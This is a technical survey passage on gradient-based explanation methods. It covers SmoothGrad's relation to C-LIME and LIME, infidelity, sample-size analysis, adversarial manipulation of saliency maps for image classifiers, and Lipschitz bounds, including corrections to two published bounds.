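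Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for models with jumps because Stein's identity fails for them. Consider a decision tree for loans that outputs 0.2 below an income threshold and 0.8 above it. For an applicant exactly at the threshold, with σ = 0.5 in standardised income, C-LIME gives a slope of 0.48 and SmoothGrad gives zero. C-LIME's slope is the gradient of f_σ, so C-LIME explains the smoothed model even where SmoothGrad cannot, which makes it the better choice for trees and forests. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), whose method needs gradients of models that may not be differentiable, lists both Gaussian smoothing and a local linear fit as reasonable substitutes but uses an average of finite differences.

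Standard LIME differs from C-LIME in several ways, of which the sample weights matter least. Tan, Tian and Li show in *GLIME* (2023) that one can always absorb the weights into the sampling distribution. If the samples are Gaussian and the weights are exp(−‖ε‖²/ν²), the weighted fit equals an unweighted fit with noise of variance 1/(1/σ² + 2/ν²). The weighted fit therefore still matches SmoothGrad, but at a lower noise level. For σ = ν = 0.5, the effective standard deviation is 0.29.

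If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equal across features, LIME limited to K features would, with enough samples, return the K entries of the SmoothGrad map that are largest in absolute value, with zeros elsewhere. LIME selects the features with the Lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, and then refits them by least squares. The Lasso would keep the K features with the largest slopes, and the refit would leave those slopes unchanged.

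LIME's on/off features cannot be reconciled with SmoothGrad in this way, because a LIME coefficient estimates what a feature's presence contributes, whereas a C-LIME slope estimates how fast the score changes with the feature's value. In the earlier saturation example, min(x, 1) at x = 2, LIME gives the feature a coefficient of 1, the full drop in the score from removing it. C-LIME with σ = 0.2 gives practically zero, because almost all the noisy copies stay where the function is flat. By default, LIME also sorts continuous features of tabular data into intervals, so its coefficients compare intervals instead of estimating slopes.

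LIME's image samples are also far from the original image. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues measured a typical distance of about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. On/off features also can't capture some model behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no pattern of missing patches can explain.

The match also requires enough samples for the regression to have a unique solution. C-LIME estimates d slopes and an intercept, so it needs at least d + 1 noisy copies. With fewer copies, infinitely many linear models fit the scores perfectly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires at least 150,529 copies, whereas SmoothGrad users typically take 50.

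### The effect of a ridge penalty

A common way to choose among those models is a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the loss and so favours small slopes. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues derive the resulting map:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

For Σ = σ²I, this is expected SmoothGrad multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ). With σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the penalty shrinks every entry to about 1% of its size. Because the factor is the same for every entry, the ranking of the features does not change, and a heatmap scaled to its own largest value would look the same.

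The ranking can change if the noise differs between features. Suppose the model has equal slopes for two features, but the first receives noise with standard deviation 1 and the second 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty multiplies the first slope by 0.91 and the second by 0.09, so the first feature appears ten times as important as the second.

In standard LIME for images, the penalty can dominate the fit and push the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues calculated that with 20 super-pixels and the default kernel width of 0.25, a copy with half its super-pixels missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy missing just one gets about 10⁻⁷, and only about two in 100,000 random copies are missing one or none. Nearly all the weights are therefore tiny compared with the default penalty of 1. Even with 16,384 samples, an example image's explanations changed considerably from one random seed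 to another. When Tan and colleagues instead drew samples close to the image and weighted them equally, 200 to 400 samples gave stable explanations.

### Experiments on tabular data

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on three classification datasets. The first was simulated, with 1,000 points in two dimensions. The second described 10,503 Polish companies, some of which went bankrupt, and the third described 12,330 online shopping sessions, some of which ended in a purchase. The team discarded categorical features, which left 15 features for the companies and 11 for the shopping sessions. For each dataset, they trained a small network with 10 units per hidden layer and ELU activations, which are similar to ReLUs but have no kink. Test accuracy was between 96% and 99.8%.

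For every test point, the team computed both explanations with σ = 1 and added up the absolute differences between their entries. The average difference shrank as the number of samples grew, and the explanations were nearly equal by about 100 samples on all three datasets, far fewer than the team's theoretical bounds require. On the bankruptcy data, the two methods converged faster with less noise and more slowly for an undertrained network with 86% accuracy.

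These are favourable conditions for the theorem. One hundred samples are more than six times as many as the 16 unknowns in the largest regression, so the result does not carry over to images. ELU networks have no jumps, and the team tested no trees. The noise was also large. The features of the two real datasets were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so noise with σ = 1 spreads each feature as widely around a single company as it varies across the whole dataset, and these explanations were hardly local.

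### Infidelity

The least-squares view suggests judging an explanation by how well it predicts changes in the score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) made this into a measure called infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let I be a random change that one subtracts from the input, and let Φ be the attribution map. Then

infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

When a perturbation I is subtracted from the input x, the explanation Φ predicts that the score will fall by I·Φ. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I), and infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. The user chooses the distribution of I. The perturbation can be small noise, the removal of random squares from a picture, or the difference between the input and a blank image.

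Yeh and colleagues derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity:

Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IIᵀ G(I)],

where G(I) is the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x. They describe it as a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, because it averages gradients along lines and then averages over many lines with weights IIᵀ. If I is Gaussian noise with mean zero, the formula reduces to the C-LIME slope, so expected SmoothGrad has the lowest infidelity of all maps for that noise. For x³ at zero, the average gradient from −I to 0 is I². Weighting it by I² gives E[I⁴]/E[I²] = 3σ² again.

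The minimiser depends on the distribution of I. For tiny changes to single features, it is the plain gradient. Yeh and colleagues set I to the difference between the input and a noisy baseline in their experiment on MNIST handwritten digits. The plain gradient had an infidelity of 4.12, SmoothGrad 1.84, and the map that minimises infidelity for this distribution 0.51. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the maps by the input and removed random squares, smoothing only reduced infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24, compared with 0.04 for the minimiser.

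They also proved a condition under which smoothing an explanation makes it more faithful. The smoothed map's infidelity is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original maps at the noisy copies. C₁ is small if the score's response to I varies little between the copies, relative to the explanation's errors. C₂ is small if those errors have opposite signs at different copies and cancel. The theorem's requirement that C₁ ≤ 1/√2 is too lenient, because the factor is positive only for C₁ below 1/4. With C₁ = 0.04, the theorem guarantees an improvement over that average only if C₂ is below 0.6.

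In a small study, 16 people looked at explanations and guessed whether a classifier relied on a picture or its caption. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the map that minimises infidelity. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than the plain gradient (0.38 against 0.55), but this did not help participants in practice, since guessing would also give 50%. The map that minimises infidelity had an advantage because the team defined its changes as removing either the picture or the caption, the two things participants had to tell apart.

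### Eight methods as local approximations

Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, attribute this to methods approximating the model in different neighbourhoods and by different criteria. They describe eight methods as fitting a linear model around x:

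| Method | Copies of the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Score |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradient |
| Saliency map | Gaussian noise added, σ → 0 | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Random features removed, few removals favoured | Score |
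| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, with weights from game theory | Score |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Change in score |

For SmoothGrad, the linear model's weights w minimise the average of ‖∇f(x + εᵢ) − w‖² over the n noisy copies. The solution is the mean of the n gradients, which equals SmoothGrad for any n, whereas C-LIME agrees with SmoothGrad only as the number of samples goes to infinity. But the mean of any set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so we learn little about SmoothGrad from this match. The connection through C-LIME is more informative because its linear model is fitted to scores.

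Matching gradients is also insensitive to jumps. Han and colleagues claim that the loss is zero only if the model and its approximation differ by a constant. The step function is a counterexample, since its gradient is zero wherever it exists, the same as a flat line's.

They also use their framework to design a new method, a sparse SmoothGrad that adds a penalty for each nonzero entry. They write that it has no closed-form solution, but it does have one for a linear approximation, because the loss splits into a separate term for each feature. The solution keeps every SmoothGrad entry whose square exceeds the penalty and sets the others to zero.

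The same paper contains a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class G can achieve over the whole input space. Then for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). To prove this, take the input at which the explanation has its largest error. That error is at least d(f, G) by definition, and the line from x to that input is a neighbourhood containing it. For x³ between −1 and 1, the best straight line is 0.75x, which is off by up to 0.25. The SmoothGrad line at zero with σ = 0.1 has a slope of 0.03 and is off by 0.97 at x = 1.

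The theorem is correct but weak. It guarantees a poor fit at only one point in the second neighbourhood, which can extend arbitrarily far from x. This amounts to the fact that a straight line cannot fit a curved function everywhere, and it does not show that an explanation fails at inputs a user cares about.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test they call model recovery, which a method passes if it returns the true weights when the model is itself linear. On continuous data, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the saliency map pass. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression that predicts countries' life expectancy. The test cannot help choose σ, however, because SmoothGrad recovers a linear model at every noise level.

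They also took a neural network trained on the same data, perturbed the features each method ranked as unimportant, and measured how much the prediction changed. SmoothGrad and the saliency map did best when the perturbation was Gaussian noise, and the other methods did best when it set features to zero. An evaluation therefore favours methods that use the same kind of perturbation as it does.

### Later extensions and objections

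*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts this framework and places it alongside methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples or internal components. Fanale (2026) proposes a different unification in *GRALIS*, representing LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients as weighted integrals. This unification relies on the Riesz representation theorem, which applies to attributions that depend linearly and continuously on the model.

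Fanale excludes "saliency methods with smoothing" as nonlinear. This is right if one averages absolute gradients, but signed SmoothGrad is linear in the model. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected map of αf + βg is α times the map of f plus β times the map of g. Stein's identity also expresses the expected map as a weighted integral over the Gaussian noise, where the weight on f(x + ε) for feature i is εᵢ/σ².

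*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a common regression formula for LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and warns that LIME can assign importance to suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. For example, suppose a thermometer reading x₁ is the air temperature plus heat from the device, and x₂ measures the device's heat. A model that estimates the air temperature as x₁ − x₂ needs x₂, although x₂ is unrelated to the air temperature. C-LIME and SmoothGrad both give x₂ a slope of −1. This slope describes the model correctly, but it would mislead someone who took it as evidence that x₂ is related to the air temperature.

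*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that one cannot deduce anything about a model from a single local explanation without also knowing that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. For example, at zero with σ = 0.5, the cubic x³ and the line 0.75x have the same C-LIME slope and intercept, so the explanation cannot distinguish a model that is flat at zero from one that rises steadily. The regression's goodness of fit, 60% for the cubic and 100% for the line, would distinguish them, but a SmoothGrad map does not include it.

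## How many samples the average needs

Expected SmoothGrad is an average over infinitely many noise vectors, but people compute actual maps from far fewer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses 20. The error of a finite map depends on how one estimates the gradient of f_σ, and there are three ways to do it:

- SmoothGrad averages gradients: (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ).
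- Stein's identity suggests averaging noise times score: (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(x + εᵢ)/σ².
- C-LIME fits a least-squares line to the scores and takes its slopes.

For a continuous network, all three approach ∇f_σ(x) as n grows, but at very different speeds. Only SmoothGrad needs access to gradients.

### Averaged gradients

The n gradients are independent draws from one distribution, so the average squared distance between their mean and the true mean is

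E‖SmoothGrad(x) − ∇f_σ(x)‖² = (E‖∇f(x + ε)‖² − ‖∇f_σ(x)‖²)/n.

If no gradient is longer than G, the root-mean-square error of an average over n samples is at most G/√n. This bound is 0.22G for 20 samples, 0.14G for 50 and 0.10G for 100. It does not depend on the number of features d, which is why SmoothGrad is practical for photographs.

Because the error falls only as 1/√n, a map can look stable while much of the error remains. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for a photograph of a dog stops changing visibly at 50 to 70 samples. At 100 samples it is still noisy over the dog's face, which they attribute to the added noise pushing pixel values outside the allowed range. Sampling error may also contribute, since going from 50 to 100 samples removes only about 30% of it.

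An error of 0.14G is small only if the average gradient is comparable to G. When the individual gradients largely cancel, their average is much shorter than they are. The zigzag function from the first section has slopes of 11 and −9 and an overall trend of 1. With σ = 0.05, the two slopes are about equally common, so their standard deviation is 10 and the error after 50 samples is 1.41, which is larger than the trend. About 24% of these estimates have the wrong sign. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 10,000 samples.

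The amount of cancellation determines how many samples a network needs. Let r be the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the gradients. It equals 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel completely. The error relative to the length of ∇f_σ is then

√((1 − r)/(rn)).

With 50 samples, the error is as large as the signal when r is about 0.02. Balduzzi and colleagues derived a correlation of 0.001 for typical pairs of inputs to an untrained ten-layer network. That value of r would make the error 4.5 times the signal, but trained networks should do better. A user can check this ratio without extra backward passes, because the average dot product between pairs of sampled gradients estimates ‖∇f_σ‖². Even when the total error is large, a few strong entries may stand out, because the error is spread over all the features.

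### Estimates from scores alone

The three estimators differ most clearly on a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w everywhere, so SmoothGrad is exact after one sample.

Noise times score is not. Writing c for the clean score f(x), one sample gives feature i the value

wᵢεᵢ²/σ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼεᵢεⱼ/σ² + cεᵢ/σ².

The first term averages to wᵢ and the others average to zero, but they are present in every sample. The estimator multiplies each feature's noise by the whole score, including the changes that come from noise in the other features. Since the average of ‖ε‖²(w·ε)² is (d + 2)σ⁴‖w‖², the variances of all d entries add up to

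(d + 1)‖w‖² + dc²/σ².

The second part grows without bound as σ shrinks. The usual remedy is to multiply the noise by the change in score, f(x + ε) − f(x) (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019, *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization*). This leaves the average unchanged because the noise has mean zero. The first part remains, so the error relative to the length of w is √((d + 1)/n).

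For a linear model, the least-squares line is exact as soon as it has the minimum of d + 1 samples, provided they do not all lie in one hyperplane. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with d = 150,528, the comparison is:

| Estimator | Error after 50 samples, relative to w | Samples for an error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Noise times change in score | 55 | 15 million |
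| Least-squares line | No unique solution | 150,529 |

A backward pass usually takes only a few times as much computation as the score, so this gap makes gradients the better choice for photographs whenever they are available. The fit also involves a matrix with 22.7 billion entries. Choosing perpendicular directions avoids solving a system of that size, because the slope along each direction is then the change in score divided by the step.

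Berahas and colleagues studied these estimators for training robots and other agents without derivatives. They showed that, for large d, averaging about 2d/(δθ²) samples of the noise times the change in score keeps the relative error below θ with probability 1 − δ. For θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is 80 samples per feature, or 12 million for the photograph. Their proof shows only that this many samples is sufficient, although they present the number as a requirement. In the linear model, the number of samples needed does grow in proportion to d.

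On 69 standard test functions with σ = 10⁻⁸, averaging noise times change in score gave a typical relative error of 0.94 with d samples and 0.36 with 8d samples. Interpolation along d perpendicular directions had an error of about 0.000004. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019), by the same team, also found finite differences and interpolation much more efficient than smoothing estimators.

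With noise that small, almost any smooth function is practically linear. SmoothGrad's noise is large enough for the network to bend, and a line through d + 1 points is then a poor estimate of ∇f_σ. If s² is the variance of the score that the best line leaves unexplained, the squared error of the fitted slopes is roughly

s²d/(σ²(n − d − 2)),

so the fit needs clearly more samples than unknowns.

In low dimensions, however, scores can be more informative than gradients. For the zigzag with one feature, σ = 0.05 and 50 samples, the error is 1.41 for averaged gradients, 0.20 for noise times change in score and 0.017 for the fitted line. Averaged gradients do worst because the zigzag changes the score by at most 0.02 but dominates its slope. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality implies that s²/σ² is at most the total variance of the gradients. Once n is well above d, the squared error of a fit is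 therefore at most roughly d times that of SmoothGrad, and it can be far smaller if the score has fine ripples.

### Bounds for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Agarwal and colleagues derived sample sizes that keep the error below a tolerance t with probability at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad (their Proposition 1), with gradients no longer than G, it is enough that

n ≥ C(G/t)² ln(d/δ),

where C is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME (their Theorem 3), with scores between −1 and 1, the condition is

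n ≥ C d ln(d/δ)/m²,

where m is the smallest of tσ², tσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ². C-LIME's bound has an extra factor d, which is 150,528 for the photograph, whereas ln d is only 12.

The published proof of the SmoothGrad bound loses a factor of d when it combines the errors of the individual entries, but the bound itself is correct. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on how far a function of independent samples strays from its mean, gives an error of at most

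(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) G/√n

with probability 1 − δ. This version has no unknown constant and does not depend on d. With 50 samples, the error is below 0.49G in at least 95% of cases.

The C-LIME bound is much looser. It grows without limit as x approaches the origin because the proof uses the formula for a line without an intercept. In a regression with an intercept, moving the origin does not change the slopes. The bound also grows as σ shrinks, whereas in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, less noise meant faster convergence. They suspect that their worst-case analysis causes this mismatch. The bound has to cover functions with jumps, for which the unexplained variance need not shrink with the noise. For a smooth function, the unexplained variance shrinks faster than σ², so the fit becomes easier.

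For 15 features, σ = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the C-LIME bound would require more than 8,500 samples even if C were 1. In the experiments, however, the two methods nearly agreed at about 100 samples.

### A finite average still jumps

If we fix the noise vectors, a 50-sample SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the average of 50 shifted copies of f, but that average is not f_σ.

For a ReLU network, each shifted copy is piecewise linear, so the average of finitely many copies is too, and its gradient still jumps at the borders between regions. Averaging more copies makes the jumps smaller and more numerous, but only the infinite average removes them. For a single unit max(0, w·x), the gradient of f_σ rises smoothly from zero to w as x crosses the border, while the 50-sample gradient rises in 50 steps, each 2% of w.

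A map that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the map by a fixed amount. Guarantees proved for f_σ therefore apply to the sampled map only with sampling error added. If the expected map changes by at most Δ between two inputs, the sampled maps can differ by up to Δ plus the sampling errors at both inputs. Even two maps of the same photograph, each from 50 fresh noise vectors, can differ by a root-mean-square distance of up to 0.2G.

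Agarwal and colleagues compared the explanation of each test point with those of ten slightly perturbed neighbours. The largest difference shrank as the number of samples grew. For SmoothGrad it levelled off at about 200 samples, at a value closer to zero than for C-LIME.

Reusing the same noise vectors makes the maps repeatable but does not remove the sampling error. The error bounds above also assume that the input does not depend on the noise. An attacker who knows the noise vectors can search for an input where the sampled map is unusually far from the expected one. Certificates for attribution maps need an explicit correction for sampling error.

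### Faster and black-box estimators

*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) proposes SmoothDiff, which replaces most of the sampling with calculation. A network's gradient is a product of its layers' derivatives (Jacobians). SmoothDiff splits the expected gradient into expected Jacobians across the network, and targets only the non-linear units that cause shattering. Hill and colleagues report a speedup of more than two orders of magnitude. The comparison is presumably with averages over many samples, because SmoothDiff needs at least one backward pass and so can be at most 50 times faster than a 50-sample map.

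Averaging layer by layer is generally an approximation, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose a network applies a ReLU twice, which has the same effect as applying it once. At x = 0, both units are active for the same half of the noisy copies, so the expected slope is 0.5. Averaging each unit's slope separately and multiplying the results would give 0.25. More samples bring SmoothGrad closer to ∇f_σ, but they would not remove the error from averaging layer by layer.

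*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated noisy evaluations. Its method, Semantic Pullbacks, softens the on/off switching inside the network with a formula. The method has a similar aim to SmoothGrad but does not estimate the same quantity. The paper also combines the two.

Some users can query a model but cannot compute its gradients. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, tested a gradient estimate from 5,000 scores per image, based on the noise-times-score formula. They deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them and measured the average relative drop in the model's score, so higher values are better:

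| Images | Replacement for deleted pixels | SmoothGrad | Estimate from scores | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Blank | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| Clothing | Blank | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet | Blurred image | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 0.856 | 0.729 | 0.743 |

The digit and clothing images have 784 pixels each, which gave about six queries per feature. On these images, the estimate matched SmoothGrad. The ImageNet photographs had 268,203 input values, or about 54 features per query. For a linear model with independent noise, the relative error would be at least 0.4 on the small images and 7.3 on ImageNet. To limit this error, Cai and Wunder blurred the noise on ImageNet so that neighbouring pixels changed together, although they acknowledge that the estimator assumes independent noise.

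The test with blurred replacements cannot show how accurate the estimate is, because SmoothGrad itself did worse than a random order. Cai and Wunder attribute SmoothGrad's poor result to saturation. With Gaussian replacements, SmoothGrad clearly beat the random order, but the estimate did not.

Their own method, GEEX, adds up gradient estimates along a path from a reference image to the input image and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two. With the same 5,000 queries, it scored 0.795 and 0.906 in the two ImageNet tests, against 0.881 and 0.916 for Integrated Gradients. GEEX approximates a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, so its results do not show that 5,000 queries are enough to reproduce a SmoothGrad map of a photograph.

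## How small input changes rewrite an explanation, and how smoothing limits them

Two SmoothGrad maps of the same photograph differ because of sampling error, and using more noise vectors reduces that error. A map can also change if someone alters the photograph slightly. Using more noise vectors does not remove this change, because the expected maps of the original and altered photographs differ.

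Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much small input changes alter an explanation, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. They tested the saliency map, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of the network's units with their activity on a reference image. Their main measure was top-K overlap with K = 1,000, the share of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels that two maps have in common. Two unrelated rankings of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph would have an overlap of about 2%.

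Randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, left an average overlap of less than 30% for all three methods. Deliberate attacks were far more damaging, although the predicted class never changed and the network's confidence barely changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disrupt.

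Top-K overlap can exaggerate how much change a viewer would notice. Under random noise, the maps kept their overall shape and changed only in local patches. Ghorbani and colleagues found that how far a map's centre of mass moved matched the visible change better.

For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction in which the map changes fastest with the direction in which the score changes fastest. The two were close to perpendicular, so an attacker can alter the explanation while barely changing the prediction.

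As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the saliency map is still correct at both inputs, because the network's gradient does differ between them. Getting a steadier map requires either a network whose gradient varies less between nearby inputs or a different quantity to map. SmoothGrad uses a different quantity, the gradient of f_σ.

### Maps that match a chosen target

Ghorbani and colleagues mostly disrupted maps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made maps match a target of their choice. They attacked six methods:

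- the plain gradient
- gradient times input
- Integrated Gradients
- guided backpropagation
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the layers
- pattern attribution, which backpropagates through weights multiplied by patterns learned from data

For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that the explanation map for the network VGG-16 would match that of another, randomly chosen photograph. A picture of a dog, for example, received the map of a cat. In another case, the map showed a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and every classification stayed the same. The vector of class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001, so a user would not have noticed the manipulation from the network's output.

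The team obtained comparable results with AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and also succeeded on CIFAR-10. The weakness therefore isn't limited to one network or to methods that use the raw gradient. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes instability under small input changes as a common problem with attribution methods. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), the maps of normally trained networks degraded quickly under Gaussian noise that didn't change the predictions.

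### The curvature of the equal-output surface

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks geometrically. With two features, the inputs that receive the same score as x form a curve, like a contour line on a map. With d features, they form a surface of d − 1 dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface because the score does not change along it. An attacker who keeps the score fixed moves along the surface, so the gradient's direction can change only if the surface bends.

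If the contour line is a circle of radius 10, a step of 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 0.6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same step turns it by 57 degrees. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so it is 0.1 for the first circle and 10 for the second. A surface in many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its principal curvatures describe these bends.

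Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length. This normalisation leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. For two inputs p and q on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| D(p, q) ≤ βC D(p, q),

where λ is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood and D(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. The bound requires that

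- the network uses softplus units, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), which approach ReLUs as the sharpness β grows
- p and q have the same score and lie in a small ball, and the part of the surface inside the ball is connected
- the gradient on that part of the surface is never shorter than some positive number c

The proof first bounds the network's second derivatives. The slope of a softplus unit changes at a rate of at most β/4, so the size of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is at most βC̃, where C̃ depends on the weights. Curvature equals the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so it is at most βC̃/c. Adding up the turning along the path gives the result, with C = C̃/c.

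For a ReLU network, β is infinite, so the bound becomes infinite too. The equal-output surface for a logit consists of flat pieces that meet at edges, and the gradient changes direction only at those edges. The factor 1/c also matters, because the gradient can change direction quickly where the score is nearly flat. If the surface folds, D(p, q) can be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images may be far apart along the surface.

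The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for its numerical value. C̃ contains products of the norms of all the weight matrices, so for a 16-layer network whose matrices all have a norm of 10, it would be about 10³². The theorem also gives only an upper limit on manipulation, so it doesn't show that a network with a large bound is easy to manipulate. The experiments provide that evidence. Dombrowski and colleagues used the bound's dependence on β to design a defence, β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a softplus copy of the network.

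### What Gaussian smoothing guarantees

SmoothGrad reduces curvature in a different way, by taking the gradient of f_σ, which is smooth even if f is a ReLU network. How fast that gradient can change depends on σ and on a property of f. Suppose first that the gradient of f has norm at most G everywhere.

1. Choose a unit vector u and let h(z) = u·∇f(z), the slope of f in that direction. It lies between −G and G. Averaging h over the noise gives u·∇f_σ, which is the SmoothGrad map's component along u.
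2. The noise-times-value formula gives the derivative of this average along another unit vector v. It is E[(v·ε) h(x + ε)]/σ².
3. Because h never exceeds G in size, the derivative is at most G·E|v·ε|/σ². The number v·ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ.
4. The result holds for all directions u and v. The Lipschitz constant of expected SmoothGrad is therefore at most √(2/π)·G/σ, or about 0.80G/σ.

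*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) states the main step as a lemma about bounded functions and uses it to certify predictions. Here the lemma applies to each component of the gradient. The resulting bound does not depend on the number of features, and it holds without softplus units and for pairs of inputs with different scores.

This limit is also as small as possible, because f(x) = |x| reaches it. For this function, G is 1 and the smoothed slope is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, which rises at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0.

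The other bound assumes that the score itself never exceeds F in size. The second derivative of f_σ along v is

E[((v·ε)² − σ²) f(x + ε)]/σ⁴.

This is at most F/σ² times the average of |Z² − 1| for a standard Gaussian Z, which is about 0.97. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most about 0.97F/σ². Wang and colleagues give a bound of 2F/σ² in their Theorem 2, which is correct but about twice as large because they bound the terms with (v·ε)² and σ² separately. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives the same 2F/σ² bound for a smoothed loss function.

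A probability lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting one half bounds its absolute value by F = 1/2 without changing the gradient. The constant is then at most 0.48/σ² for any network. A logit has no such general limit, so one needs a bound on its gradient instead.

Certificates for predictions use a similar bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that if f lies between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which again depends only on the noise. This limits how fast the smoothed score changes, whereas the bounds for SmoothGrad limit how fast that score's gradient changes.

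### Errors in two published bounds

Theorem 2 of Agarwal and colleagues gives the constant for SmoothGrad as G/(2σ), which is smaller than 0.80G/σ. The function |x| violates this bound. With σ = 1, the smoothed slope is 0 at x = 0 and 0.080 at x = 0.1, but the theorem limits the difference to 0.050.

The mistake comes from mixing two conventions for total variation, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One integrates the absolute difference between the two densities, and the other takes half of that integral. The proof uses the full integral but applies Pinsker's inequality in the form that holds for the half. Doubling the result corrects the error and gives G/σ.

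The exact total variation gives a better constant. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance r apart, it is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 in the halved convention. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, use this formula in a study of filtered noise. It follows that two expected SmoothGrad maps differ by at most

2G(2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1).

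For small r this is 0.80Gr/σ, which matches the derivation above. The two main conclusions of Agarwal and colleagues still hold after the correction. The constant is proportional to 1/σ and does not depend on the number of features. For continuous networks, C-LIME has the same bound because its expected map is the same.

The formula can also cover noise that keeps inputs within the allowed pixel range. Khilji and colleagues prove that restricting the two Gaussian distributions of noisy inputs to the same fixed convex set does not increase the difference between them. The valid images form a box, which is convex, so averaging gradients over Gaussian noise restricted to this box keeps the constant 0.80G/σ. However, the result is generally no longer the gradient of the model averaged over the same noise.

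The bound can fail when the Gaussians are restricted to a set that isn't convex. With σ = 0.15 and centres 0.01 apart, the total variation distance between the full Gaussians is about 0.027. Khilji and colleagues found an L-shaped set for which the distance between the restricted Gaussians is more than 0.002 larger. Discarding some noisy copies, such as those with low confidence, could have the same effect.

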